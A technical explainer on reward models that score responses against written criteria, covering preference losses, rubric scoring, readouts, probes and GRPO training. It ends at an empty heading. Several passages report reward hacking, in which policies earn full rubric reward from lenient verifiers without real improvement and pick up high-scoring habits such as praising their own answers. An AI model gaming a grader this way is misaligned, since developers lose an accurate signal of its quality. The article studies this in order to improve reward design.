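# Reward Models Fine-Tuned to Judge Responses Against Explicit Criteria: Design Choices and Failure Modes

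## What is a reward model that judges by stated criteria?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's output. Developers use the scores mostly to train language models. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model is usually a language model too, because scoring a text takes some ability to read it. Developers build it from a pretrained model, called its backbone.

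Most reward models estimate a response's general quality. A newer kind judges whether the response satisfies a written criterion. Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. A general reward model gives the reply a single number, such as 2.7. A criterion-based model takes both the reply and a criterion, such as "states that the combination raises bleeding risk", and returns either a met/not met verdict or a score on a scale for that criterion. A rubric is a set of such criteria for one task, usually with weights. Some papers use "checklist", "principles" or "unit tests" to mean much the same thing.

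### Learning from preferences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, described a method that general reward models still broadly follow. They started with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and added a linear function on its final embedding, the list of numbers the network has computed by the end of the text. The function multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the score. The researchers trained the model on the choices of human labelers, who picked the best of four responses to each prompt. They had noticed early on that people struggle to give consistent absolute ratings, and that comparisons are almost as useful for training.

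Later work mostly asks labelers to choose between two responses and trains with the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Write $r_\theta(x, y)$ for the score that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$, $y^+$ for the response the labeler preferred and $y^-$ for the other one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y^+) - r_\theta(x, y^-)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

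The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the labeler prefers the first response. If the two scores are equal, that probability is 50% and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to about 0.13. So training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

This formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the loss. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) therefore note in *HelpSteer2* that a response that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 2 on another.

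The larger gap is that the label records which response won but not why. A labeler may prefer one ibuprofen reply for its warning about bleeding, its friendlier tone, or just its extra length, and the label would be the same in each case. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) warned that a model trained on such data can learn to favor long responses that are no more helpful. The reasons also vary with where the preferences were collected. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) observes that the top comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest one, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct.

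In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiment, a policy trained on 60,000 human comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Labelers liked the summaries. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, though they had never been told to. If so, the reward model had learned this shortcut along with the labelers' goal, and nothing in the comparisons distinguished the two.

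### Putting the criterion in the weights

One remedy is to decide in advance what the model should measure and give each quality its own output. HelpSteer2, a dataset and set of reward models from Nvidia, does this for five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on every attribute. Wang and colleagues then replaced the single output on the backbone with a linear layer that produces five numbers, and trained each number to match the human rating by minimizing the squared error. For policy training, they combined three of the five into one "goodness" score, 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one is known to be better.

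Designers can also build a separate module for each quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a model made of side branches that each evaluate one dimension, such as factual accuracy or style.

The advantage is that each score measures a named attribute. Because verbosity has its own score, the model is less likely to mix length into its estimate of correctness. The scores also use a fixed human rating scale, so a 3 on one prompt is comparable with a 3 on another. The model produces all five scores in a single pass through the backbone.

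But the model can only score the attributes it was trained on. None of the five outputs measures whether a reply mentions bleeding risk, and adding one that does would require new ratings and retraining. Attributes with different names can also overlap. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so two of the five outputs carry nearly the same information. The quality of the ratings also seems to matter far more than the form of the output. A model with a Llama 3 70B backbone trained on HelpSteer2 picked the better response in 88.8% of RewardBench cases. The same backbone scored only 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer data, which has the same five attributes but only one annotator per response, and 73.9% when trained on an older dataset of plain preference pairs.

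### Putting the criterion in the input

A criterion-conditioned reward model is fine-tuned to score a response against a written criterion. It takes the prompt $x$, the response $y$ and the text of the criterion $c$ as input, and outputs a score $r_\theta(x, y, c)$.

An early example is the rule model DeepMind built for its dialogue agent Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Sparrow had to follow a list of rules written in ordinary language, and human raters judged its behavior on each rule separately. DeepMind fine-tuned the rule model on those judgements. It takes the text of a rule as part of its input and answers yes or no, so one model handles all the rules. DeepMind used it alongside a separate reward model trained on preferences.

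A year later, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained an "instructable reward model" in *SALMON*. Its input ends with a list of "judging principles", and its output is still a single score of the Bradley-Terry type. A language model, not human annotators, chose the preferred responses used to train it. When they trained a policy against this reward model, the policy picked up three bad habits that scored highly: it gave general advice where the user needed a concrete solution, praised its own answers, and added lessons nobody had asked for. With an ordinary reward model, the standard fix is to collect fresh human preferences and retrain. Sun and colleagues instead kept the same reward model and added one new principle against each habit to its input. They report that this worked well.

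That is good evidence that the text had some influence on the score, but weaker evidence that the model could apply any principle it was given. SALMON's published results concern the finished policy, and *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects that nobody had systematically tested how the reward model handled unfamiliar principles. The RewardAnything model and Prometheus, a family of evaluators trained on custom scoring rubrics, belong to the same line of work.

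RLBFF, another Nvidia project, offers a more direct comparison. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to answer yes or no on whether a response fulfills a principle. A language model had extracted the principles from human-written feedback. Their baseline was a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences over similar prompts and responses. They tested both on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks of response pairs that mostly concern correctness.

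| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no principle | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained on one fixed principle (helpfulness) | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many principles, tested with one (accuracy of information) | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on many principles, tested with a fitting one per category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The model in the last row beats the one in the first by a fair margin, partly because the researchers gave it the principle that best described each category of test question, which they couldn't do for the baseline. When they used the same principle for every category, the score on JudgeBench dropped by more than five points, to about the level of the model trained on a single principle. So a large part of the benefit on that benchmark depends on knowing which criterion to apply. The approach suits rubrics well because a rubric written for a particular question provides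 that knowledge.

The criterion in the input can be as specific as its writer likes, and a new one, such as "States that the combination raises bleeding risk", needs no training run of its own. However, scoring can take more compute, since a rubric with thirty criteria can mean thirty judgements per response where HelpSteer2 needs one pass. The score also depends on how the model interprets the criterion. Unlike a model with an output trained on correctness ratings, a criterion-conditioned model can misunderstand the criterion, attend to only half of it, or ignore it and judge general quality instead.

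### Fine-tuned models and prompted judges

A general language model can also apply written criteria without being trained to do so. Such a model, called a prompted judge, is given the question, the reply and the criterion, and asked whether the reply meets the criterion. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* describes a well-known case, in which a language model grades responses against rules such as "refusals should not be judgmental". The grader learns the task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

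Papers on training with rubrics often call whatever returns the verdicts a "verifier", so readers can't tell from the word alone whether it is a fine-tuned model or a prompted one. The difference matters when interpreting the evidence. A prompted judge needs no labeled data, and developers can replace it with a better model as soon as one comes out. A fine-tuned model needs labeled data, but developers can train it to stop making a recurring mistake, and it can be built on a small base model that takes little compute to run.

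Prompted judges also differ widely from one another. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared several of them with the majority vote of three frontier models on rubrics for medical questions. GPT-5 agreed with the panel on 92.6% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 61.9%. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's disagreements were on the lenient side. In 37.1% of all its verdicts it passed a criterion that the panel failed, and in 1.0% it failed one that the panel passed. The panel also consists of models, so these figures measure agreement with stronger judges rather than accuracy itself.

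### One response or two

A reward model can judge pointwise, scoring one response at a time, or pairwise, comparing two responses and picking the better one. These terms describe how the model judges, which can differ from the form of its training data. A Bradley-Terry model is trained on pairs of responses but scores each response alone, so it is pointwise.

The classic argument for comparing responses in pairs, made in 2019, is that people are bad at giving absolute scores. This argument is much weaker when the criterion is narrow. Labelers may disagree over whether a reply deserves a 3 or a 4 for quality, but a question like "does it mention bleeding?" leaves less room for them to apply their own scales. Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no judgements of single responses for RLBFF partly for this reason.

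Their other reason was position bias, a judge's tendency to favor a response because of its position in the prompt. They tested the fine-tuned RewardAnything model, which compares responses side by side, on JudgeBench. It was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second. It was right in both orders 62.6% of the time. A judge that sees one response at a time can't make this error. It also requires fewer judgements. Eight responses need eight pointwise judgements per criterion, while comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders.

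### From verdicts to a reward

Training a policy requires a single number per response, so the verdicts on a rubric have to become one. Mahmoud and colleagues give a common formula. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. Let $g_k$ be 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

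A response's score is the sum of the weights of the positive criteria it satisfies and the absolute weights of the negative criteria it avoids, divided by the largest possible sum, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

For the patient who asks about ibuprofen and a blood thinner, take a rubric with three criteria:

- "states that the combination raises bleeding risk" (weight 3)
- "advises contacting a clinician and says why" (weight 2)
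- "contains irrelevant material" (weight -1)

A reply might read, "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding when you are on a blood thinner. Talk to your doctor before you take it." This meets the first criterion, which earns 3 points, and contains nothing irrelevant, which earns the 1 point for the third. The second criterion is compound, meaning that it states more than one requirement, and the reply meets only half of it. The reply includes the advice to talk to a doctor but not the reason, for example to get a suggestion for a safer painkiller. A strict verifier therefore returns "not met", and the reward is (3 + 0 + 1)/6 = 4/6.

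A lenient verifier might let the advice pass without its reason, perhaps because the sentence about bleeding seems to imply one. The same response would then get a reward of 6/6. Errors like this are common. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a prompted verifier credited a criterion but all three panel models rejected it. Another model sorted the cases by cause and attributed about one in six to responses that made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier.

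*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) instead divide by the total positive weight. The first also subtracts the weights of the negative criteria that a response triggers and clips the result to between 0 and 1. For the ibuprofen rubric, the two conventions compare as follows:

| Reply and verifier | Divide by all absolute weights | Divide by positive weights |
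|---|---|---|
| Risk stated, advice without a reason; strict verifier | 4/6 | 3/5 |
| Same reply; lenient verifier | 6/6 | 5/5 |
| Same reply plus a paragraph on the history of aspirin; strict verifier | 3/6 | 2/5 |
| Empty reply | 1/6 | 0 |
| Only the paragraph on aspirin | 0 | 0 (cut off from -1/5) |

The first convention gives an empty reply credit for avoiding irrelevant material, which looks odd. The second, because of its cut-off, gives an empty reply and a purely irrelevant one the same score. Apart from that cut-off, both conventions rank the replies to a given question in the same order, because each score is the same net total of points, shifted and rescaled.

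How much the shift and scale matter depends on the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular choice for rubric rewards. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, so it doesn't need the second network that older methods train to predict rewards.

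This step cancels any shift or rescaling that applies to a whole group, so the two denominators give the same advantages when the cut-off has no effect. It also removes the arbitrary per-prompt offset in Bradley-Terry scores. Under GRPO, the argument for explicit criteria therefore depends less on comparability across prompts and more on control over what earns the reward. If all the responses in a group get identical verdicts, they provide no learning signal for the policy.

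Suppose the policy writes four replies about ibuprofen. The first meets every criterion and scores 6/6. The second is the reply with the unexplained advice, which scores 4/6. The third states the risk but never mentions a clinician and digresses into the history of aspirin, scoring 3/6. The fourth is brief and useless and scores 1/6. With a strict verifier, the complete reply has an advantage of about 1.39 and the one with unexplained advice about 0.28, so training favors including the explanation. With the lenient verifier, both replies score 6/6 and have an advantage of about 0.94, so the policy can earn the full reward without learning to give the reason. This is a small instance of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

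## How does a language model produce a score for one criterion?

A strict verifier gave the ibuprofen reply with the unexplained advice 4/6, and a lenient one gave it 6/6. Such a gap can come from the model or from the readout, which is the method developers use to extract a verdict from the model. Even with its weights fixed, a model can score the same reply quite differently under different readouts.

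All readouts start from the same computation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state. At the last token of the prompt, the model multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by a learned vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities for the next token:

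$$P(t) = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot h)}{\sum_v \exp(u_v \cdot h)}.$$

### Four ways to read a verdict

In the most familiar method, the model writes "Yes" or "No", sometimes after a rationale, and a short program extracts the verdict from the text. Suppose the criterion is "advises contacting a clinician and says why", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.56 and "No" 0.24, with the rest spread over words like "Partially". Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the verdict is "Yes" and the reply gets full credit. Sampling picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so about a quarter of runs produce a "No".

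Another option is to skip the writing and compare the two probabilities:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}), \qquad p = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is about 0.85 and $p$ is 0.70. If the other two verdicts on the ibuprofen rubric are certain, the reward becomes (3 + 2 × 0.70 + 1)/6 = 0.90. Some developers use $P(\text{Yes})$ alone, which is 0.56 here and falls when the model puts probability on other words.

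The 0.70 is the model's confidence that the reply meets the whole criterion, not partial credit. The reply meets only half of the criterion, so a good judge would return a number near 0.

For graded verdicts, the counterpart is the expected value over the score tokens:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_k k \cdot P(k).$$

If a model gives the scores 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 for one reply and 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40 for another, the generated score is 4 for both. The expected value is 3.75 for the first reply and 4.30 for the second, so it distinguishes them even though their generated scores are tied.

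The last readout ignores the output vocabulary. A linear probe takes the hidden state $h_\ell$ at some layer $\ell$ and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b).$$

Developers freeze the backbone and train only $w$ and $b$, a few thousand numbers, on labeled verdicts.

The log-probability margin is already a linear probe on the final hidden state. The denominators of $P(\text{Yes})$ and $P(\text{No})$ cancel, which leaves $\Delta = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot h$, with weights that come from the model's general training. Training a new probe means looking for better weights, perhaps for an earlier layer, along with an offset $b$. Sometimes the main thing missing is an offset. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) describes models whose single-token answers collapse onto one label, and recommends fitting an offset on a small unlabeled set to see whether the model had the relevant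 information.

### What a whole-number rating loses

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how stable generated ratings are by having twelve models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each with random sampling. Nine were general models used with prompting alone, and three were trained as judges (Prometheus and two sizes of Selene). Even the most consistent models, including the larger Selene, gave their most common rating for a given response only 70–80% of the time. Prometheus did so 40–50% of the time.

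Greedy decoding removes this variation, but the ratings also cluster near the top of the scale. On a ten-point scale, Selene's average rating was between 7 and 8 even for responses that GPT-4 had rejected. On a five-point scale, the larger Selene rated GPT-4's preferred response higher in 50.0% of pairs and at least as high in 93.8%, so it gave both responses the same rating in 43.8%. Prometheus gave ties in six pairs out of ten. These ratings were for overall quality, and ratings on a narrow criterion may be less generous. Ties leave GRPO with fewer differences in score to learn from.

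The expected value recovers part of the loss for some models. Across ten benchmarks of response pairs, some with human labels and some with GPT-4's, it raised Selene's average accuracy from 78% to 82% and that of Phi-4, a prompted model, from 74% to 80%. But it lowered Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 74% to 64%, while a probe on the same model reached 78%. Prometheus didn't follow the new prompt and scored zero, though a probe on its hidden states reached 73%, compared with 66% for its generated ratings. Training a model to judge in one format can evidently make its token probabilities useless in another, even when its hidden states still carry the information.

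Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested three prompted models and the fine-tuned Prometheus 2 against human preferences. The expected value did better than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons.

A graded scale also assumes that a response can meet the criterion to different degrees. To produce yes-or-no labels for RLBFF, Wang and colleagues discarded the 13.8% of extracted principles that a response had only partially fulfilled, because the feedback did not show whether "partially" meant 10% or 90%. This makes the labels cleaner, but it leaves a yes-or-no model with few borderline training examples like the half-finished advice about ibuprofen.

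### Training the expected value directly

LMUnit is an evaluator fine-tuned to produce graded scores on written criteria. Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024), in *LMUNIT*, call such criteria "natural language unit tests". The model reads a test, a prompt and a response, optionally writes a rationale, and then returns the expected value $\hat{y}$ over the scores 0 to 6. The researchers trained it on the sum of three losses:

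$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sq}} = (y - \hat{y})^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma(\hat{y}^+ - \hat{y}^-).$$

The text loss trains the model to reproduce the rationales and scores in the training data, token by token. It penalizes all wrong scores equally, so if the right score is 1, putting probability on 5 is penalized no more than putting the same probability on 2. The squared-error loss penalizes the larger error more. The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to expected values, with an extra term that pulls the two scores together when annotators called a tie. It lets the same model learn from comparisons as well as ratings.

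The table gives average scores on six benchmarks with human labels, for two sizes of Llama 3.1 backbone.

| Training losses | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 74.55 | 81.18 |
| Text and squared error | 77.77 | 80.95 |
| All three | 77.44 | 81.68 |

Training with squared error raises the small model's average by about three points. Much of that gain comes from FLASK, a benchmark of graded ratings, where the correlation with human scores rises from 0.51 to 0.60. Adding the preference loss then lowers that average slightly. At 70B, the averages of the three versions differ by less than a point.

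The training data made a much bigger difference. A 70B model trained only on HelpSteer2 ratings averaged 73.86. Adding 10,000 Prometheus examples, which come with rubrics, raised this to 77.94, and synthetic examples with rubrics took it to 81.46, almost the score of the full mix. Synthetic examples without rubrics lowered the HelpSteer2 model's average by 2.75 points when used as ratings, but as preference pairs they raised the average of a model trained on HelpSteer2 preferences by 4.04. So, at least for a large backbone, detailed criteria in the training data helped most, and the choice of loss mattered less.

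How the score was read from the model mattered nearly as much as the data. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the trained 70B model's greedy score instead of its expected value, the average fell from 81.68 to 75.57. More than half of that drop came from RewardBench, where accuracy fell from 91.6% to 70.2%. Ties between greedy scores are the likely cause, because RewardBench requires the judge to pick one of two responses.

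### Does writing a rationale help?

A model can write a rationale to work through a criterion before it gives a verdict, but doing so lowered LMUnit's scores. On three of the benchmarks, the 70B model averaged 76.9 when trained without rationales and 77.1 when trained with them, a difference too small to mean much. When the model trained with rationales also wrote them at test time, its average dropped to 70.0. Further training on pairs of better and worse rationales raised it only to 71.1.

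Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiments suggest a reason. Let $s$ be a rationale. The model's full distribution over scores is an average over all the rationales it might write:

$$P(k) = \sum_s P(s)\, P(k \mid s).$$

A judge that writes one rationale $s$ and then reads off the score gets $P(k \mid s)$ for only that rationale. If the rationale states that the response is mediocre, the score token just repeats that conclusion, and most of the model's uncertainty is lost. When GPT-4o rated single responses on RewardBench, the standard deviation of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without a short explanation and 0.039 with one. When the expected value was used as the score, judges that scored responses did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Prometheus 2, rating single responses, rose from 64.6% to 75.2% on RewardBench when it gave no explanation. Sampling several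 rationales and averaging the scores would restore some of the spread but take several times as much compute.

But in the same experiments, small models asked to pick the better of two responses often did worse without the explanation. Prometheus 2, for example, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, another set of human preferences.

In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) show that training can also make rationales improve scores. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B to predict rubric scores with squared error on the expected value. Without rationales, its scores had an average correlation of 0.623 with the reference scores on four test sets. Training on rationales written by GPT-4 lowered this to about 0.556. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between training, where the model scores after GPT-4's reasoning, and testing, where it scores after its own. So they had the first fine-tuned model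 write new rationales for the training examples, paired these with the original scores, and retrained from the starting model. The correlation rose to 0.650. *REAL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the rationale and the expected-value score together.

Other evidence for reasoning comes from prompted models with a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that this mode made Qwen3 4B less susceptible to every bias tested, including those from response order and irrelevant details. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of text and images on multiple criteria, thinking consistently helped 8B models but did little for larger ones. The gains were bigger for checking verifiable reasoning than for judging open-ended writing. *RubricEval* (2026) also reports that reasoning made per-criterion verdicts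 more reliable, though it also used more output tokens.

These results are compatible if a rationale both adds computation and discards uncertainty. When a criterion requires a calculation or a comparison of several passages, the benefit of the added computation can easily outweigh the loss. When the model can settle the matter by reading the response once, as with "mentions bleeding", extra computation helps little, and a short explanation learned by imitation may only make the verdict less precise. This interpretation is plausible but untested, because no experiment here isolates the two effects criterion by criterion.

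### Generated text against hidden states

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2026) compared generated verdicts, log-probabilities and probes on the same four Qwen3 backbones, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It used two datasets. PointRubric has 1,042 general questions, each with six criteria and four responses of deliberately varied quality. RaR-Science-Static has 1,500 science questions, each with six to eleven criteria of its own and two responses.

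GPT-4o, a prompted judge, supplied the reference verdicts for both. In a blind check of 600 PointRubric verdicts, a human annotator agreed with GPT-4o 90.9% of the time, with important criteria weighted more heavily. They disagreed mostly on softer criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity. The check didn't cover the science criteria.

The PointRubric scores below are the weighted share of verdicts that match GPT-4o's. The science scores are macro-F1, the average of a score for detecting met criteria and a score for detecting unmet criteria. This average is lower for a judge that favors one answer. If responses meet 60% of the criteria, a judge that always answers "Yes" has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 0.375.

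| Dataset | Backbone | Generated | Log-probability | Probe | Generated, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.607 |
| Science | 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.708 |
| Science | 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.673 |
| Science | 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.642 |
| PointRubric | 0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.560 |
| PointRubric | 1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.902 |
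| PointRubric | 4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.808 |
| PointRubric | 8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.846 |

On the science questions, the 1.7B model's generated verdicts were barely better than always answering "Yes", yet a probe on the same frozen model nearly matched one on a model almost five times larger. Most of the errors in the generated verdicts were lenient. In 33.7% of all decisions the model passed a criterion that GPT-4o judged unmet, and in 4.2% it did the reverse. For example, one criterion for a question about the main process that releases energy in stars required the response to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The response only named hydrogen fusion, but the model still passed it. The probe's errors were more balanced, with 6.7% of decisions too lenient and 9.0% too strict. Only the probe was right in 33.0% of decisions, and only the generated verdict was right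 in 7.8%.

The comparison was uneven, however. The probe learned from GPT-4o's labels, and the researchers tuned its threshold on further labeled examples. The untrained log-probability judge had a fixed threshold of zero, so a bias toward "Yes" could account for part of its worse performance. The generative judge used a different prompt, with the criterion before the response, and had to answer without writing a rationale. The results therefore favor a small trained probe over an untrained judge that answers without a rationale, but they don't show how a judge that reasons at length would have done.

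The fine-tuned models are a fairer comparison for the probes because they learned from the same kind of labels. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the 1.7B model's generated verdicts on PointRubric from 0.518 to 0.902, above its probe, but they reached only 0.708 on the science questions. At 8B, fine-tuning lowered PointRubric accuracy from 0.888 to 0.846. A possible cause is that each training example contained a whole rubric with a list of verdicts, while the tests presented one criterion at a time.

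Probes also need little data. The 1.7B probe scored 0.767 with labels for 50 science questions, 0.805 with 100, and 0.834 with 1,000. The choice of layer hardly mattered from the middle of the network onward, but reading the last token did. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens gave only 0.761, probably because the response comes before the criterion in the prompt. Qwen3 processes text from left to right, so the hidden states of the response tokens can't contain anything about the criterion.

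The probe transferred to new material with some loss. Xie and colleagues added responses from two other model families, Mistral and OLMo, to the science test set without refitting anything, and the 1.7B probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. Half of the enlarged set was still the original responses, so the probe's score on the new ones alone was probably lower. In a separate test, a probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine. The medical probe scored 0.702 on science, compared with 0.754 for the science probe. All these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o.

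### The probe as a training reward

Xie and colleagues then trained the same 4B policy with GRPO against different reward models. GPT-4o graded the results on 100 held-out science questions.

| Reward model | Final rubric score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
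| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B generated verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Every reward model improved the policy a great deal. The 1.7B probe's lead over the 8B generative judge is much less certain, because the intervals overlap widely. The probe also had an advantage because it had learned to imitate GPT-4o, which then did the grading. In a blind human comparison, annotators preferred the probe-trained policy in 72 of 100 cases and the untrained one in 6. This confirms that training with the probe improved the policy, but the annotators didn't compare the probe-trained policy with the one trained on generated verdicts.

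The policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, or about ten more correct answers. The trained policy's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.7 points between runs, so the gain is modest evidence that the policy learned more than how to satisfy rubrics.

The 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed responses but produced the worst policy. In eight groups of responses sampled late in training, it gave every response a reward above 0.95, with an average standard deviation within groups of 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe. Standard GRPO divides by that standard deviation, which turns tiny reward differences into full-sized advantages, so the policy may end up learning from noise. Saturation can't fully explain the ranking, because the generative judge's rewards varied more than the 1.7B probe's and it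 still produced a lower-scoring policy. When choosing a reward model, it therefore helps to check the spread of its scores on the policy's own responses as well as its accuracy on a fixed test set.

### Five scores from one pass

Xie and colleagues' probe needs a separate judgement for each criterion, because the criterion is in the prompt. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, took it out. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 on about 95,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and froze the result. Two stronger models then rated 18,800 responses from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity. The researchers trained one probe per quality on the averaged ratings:

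$$s_k = 1 + 4\,\sigma(w_k \cdot z + b_k),$$

where $z$ combines hidden states from six layers. The reward is the mean of the five scores. This is the HelpSteer2 design again, with criteria built into the weights, so the model can't take a new criterion at test time.

On four benchmarks of response preference, the 8B version averaged 68.06%, compared with 62.46% for the preference model it was built on. Most of that gain came from the extra ratings, since a single probe trained on the average of the five ratings reached 66.98%. At 4B, the single probe was only 0.17 points behind the five probes.

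To test whether the five scores measure different things, Wang and colleagues used a language model to make 200 responses worse in one quality at a time, and human reviewers corrected the edits. Each time, the score for that quality fell the most. But making responses less clear lowered the compliance score by 0.86, almost as much as the clarity score, which fell by 0.93. Making them less accurate lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. The probe reliably detects that something got worse, but a policy would lose very little reward for a factual error.

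### What each readout costs

A written rationale is the slowest readout because the model has to generate it one token at a time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues put a typical rationale at 100 to 200 tokens, while LMUnit needs only a few for its score. In Xie and colleagues' training runs, the 8B generative judge took about 1.28 seconds per criterion even without a rationale, and the 1.7B probe took 0.08. Judging eight responses on thirty criteria would therefore take about five minutes with the generative judge and 19 seconds with the probe. Part of the speedup comes from the probe's smaller backbone. Total training time fell much less, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because judging ran in parallel and the policy's own computation took up much of the remaining time.

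Generating a rationale is still worth the extra computation when the criterion takes several steps to check, or when people need to inspect the reasons for a verdict. It is also the easiest method to start with, because it needs no labels and works with any model that returns text.

Reading a score from log-probabilities or expected values takes roughly one pass over the prompt, plus a few tokens if the score comes later in the output. It requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. This readout is the natural choice for a model trained with it, such as LMUnit. For a model that wasn't, developers should first compare a few hundred verdicts with trusted labels, since the same readout helped Phi-4 but made Qwen3 14B worse.

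A probe requires some labeled verdicts and access to hidden states, which in practice means a model with downloadable weights. The labels can be cheap. Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 for the 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts behind their reward probe. A probe therefore suits long training runs on one kind of task, where the same small judge returns millions of verdicts. It needs fresh labels periodically, because the policy's responses change during training and the probe was less accurate on responses from unfamiliar models. If the criteria never change, a multi-head probe takes even less compute. The 8B version finished all four of its benchmarks in 33 minutes, while a prompted rubric judge with the same size of backbone took more than 11 hours.

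## What training data and methods teach a model to apply criteria?

Each training example for a criterion-conditioned reward model needs a criterion, a response and a verdict. If the ibuprofen reply that tells the patient to see a doctor but gives no reason is labeled as meeting "advises contacting a clinician and says why", the model learns the lenient reading, however good the training method is. Similarly, a probe trained on GPT-4o's verdicts can at best learn to judge the way GPT-4o does, and fine-tuning the whole backbone doesn't remove that limit.

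Developers get criteria and verdicts from stronger language models, people, or both. They then train the model by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce finished judgements token by token. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own judgements and gets a reward when they match the labels.

### Labels written by models

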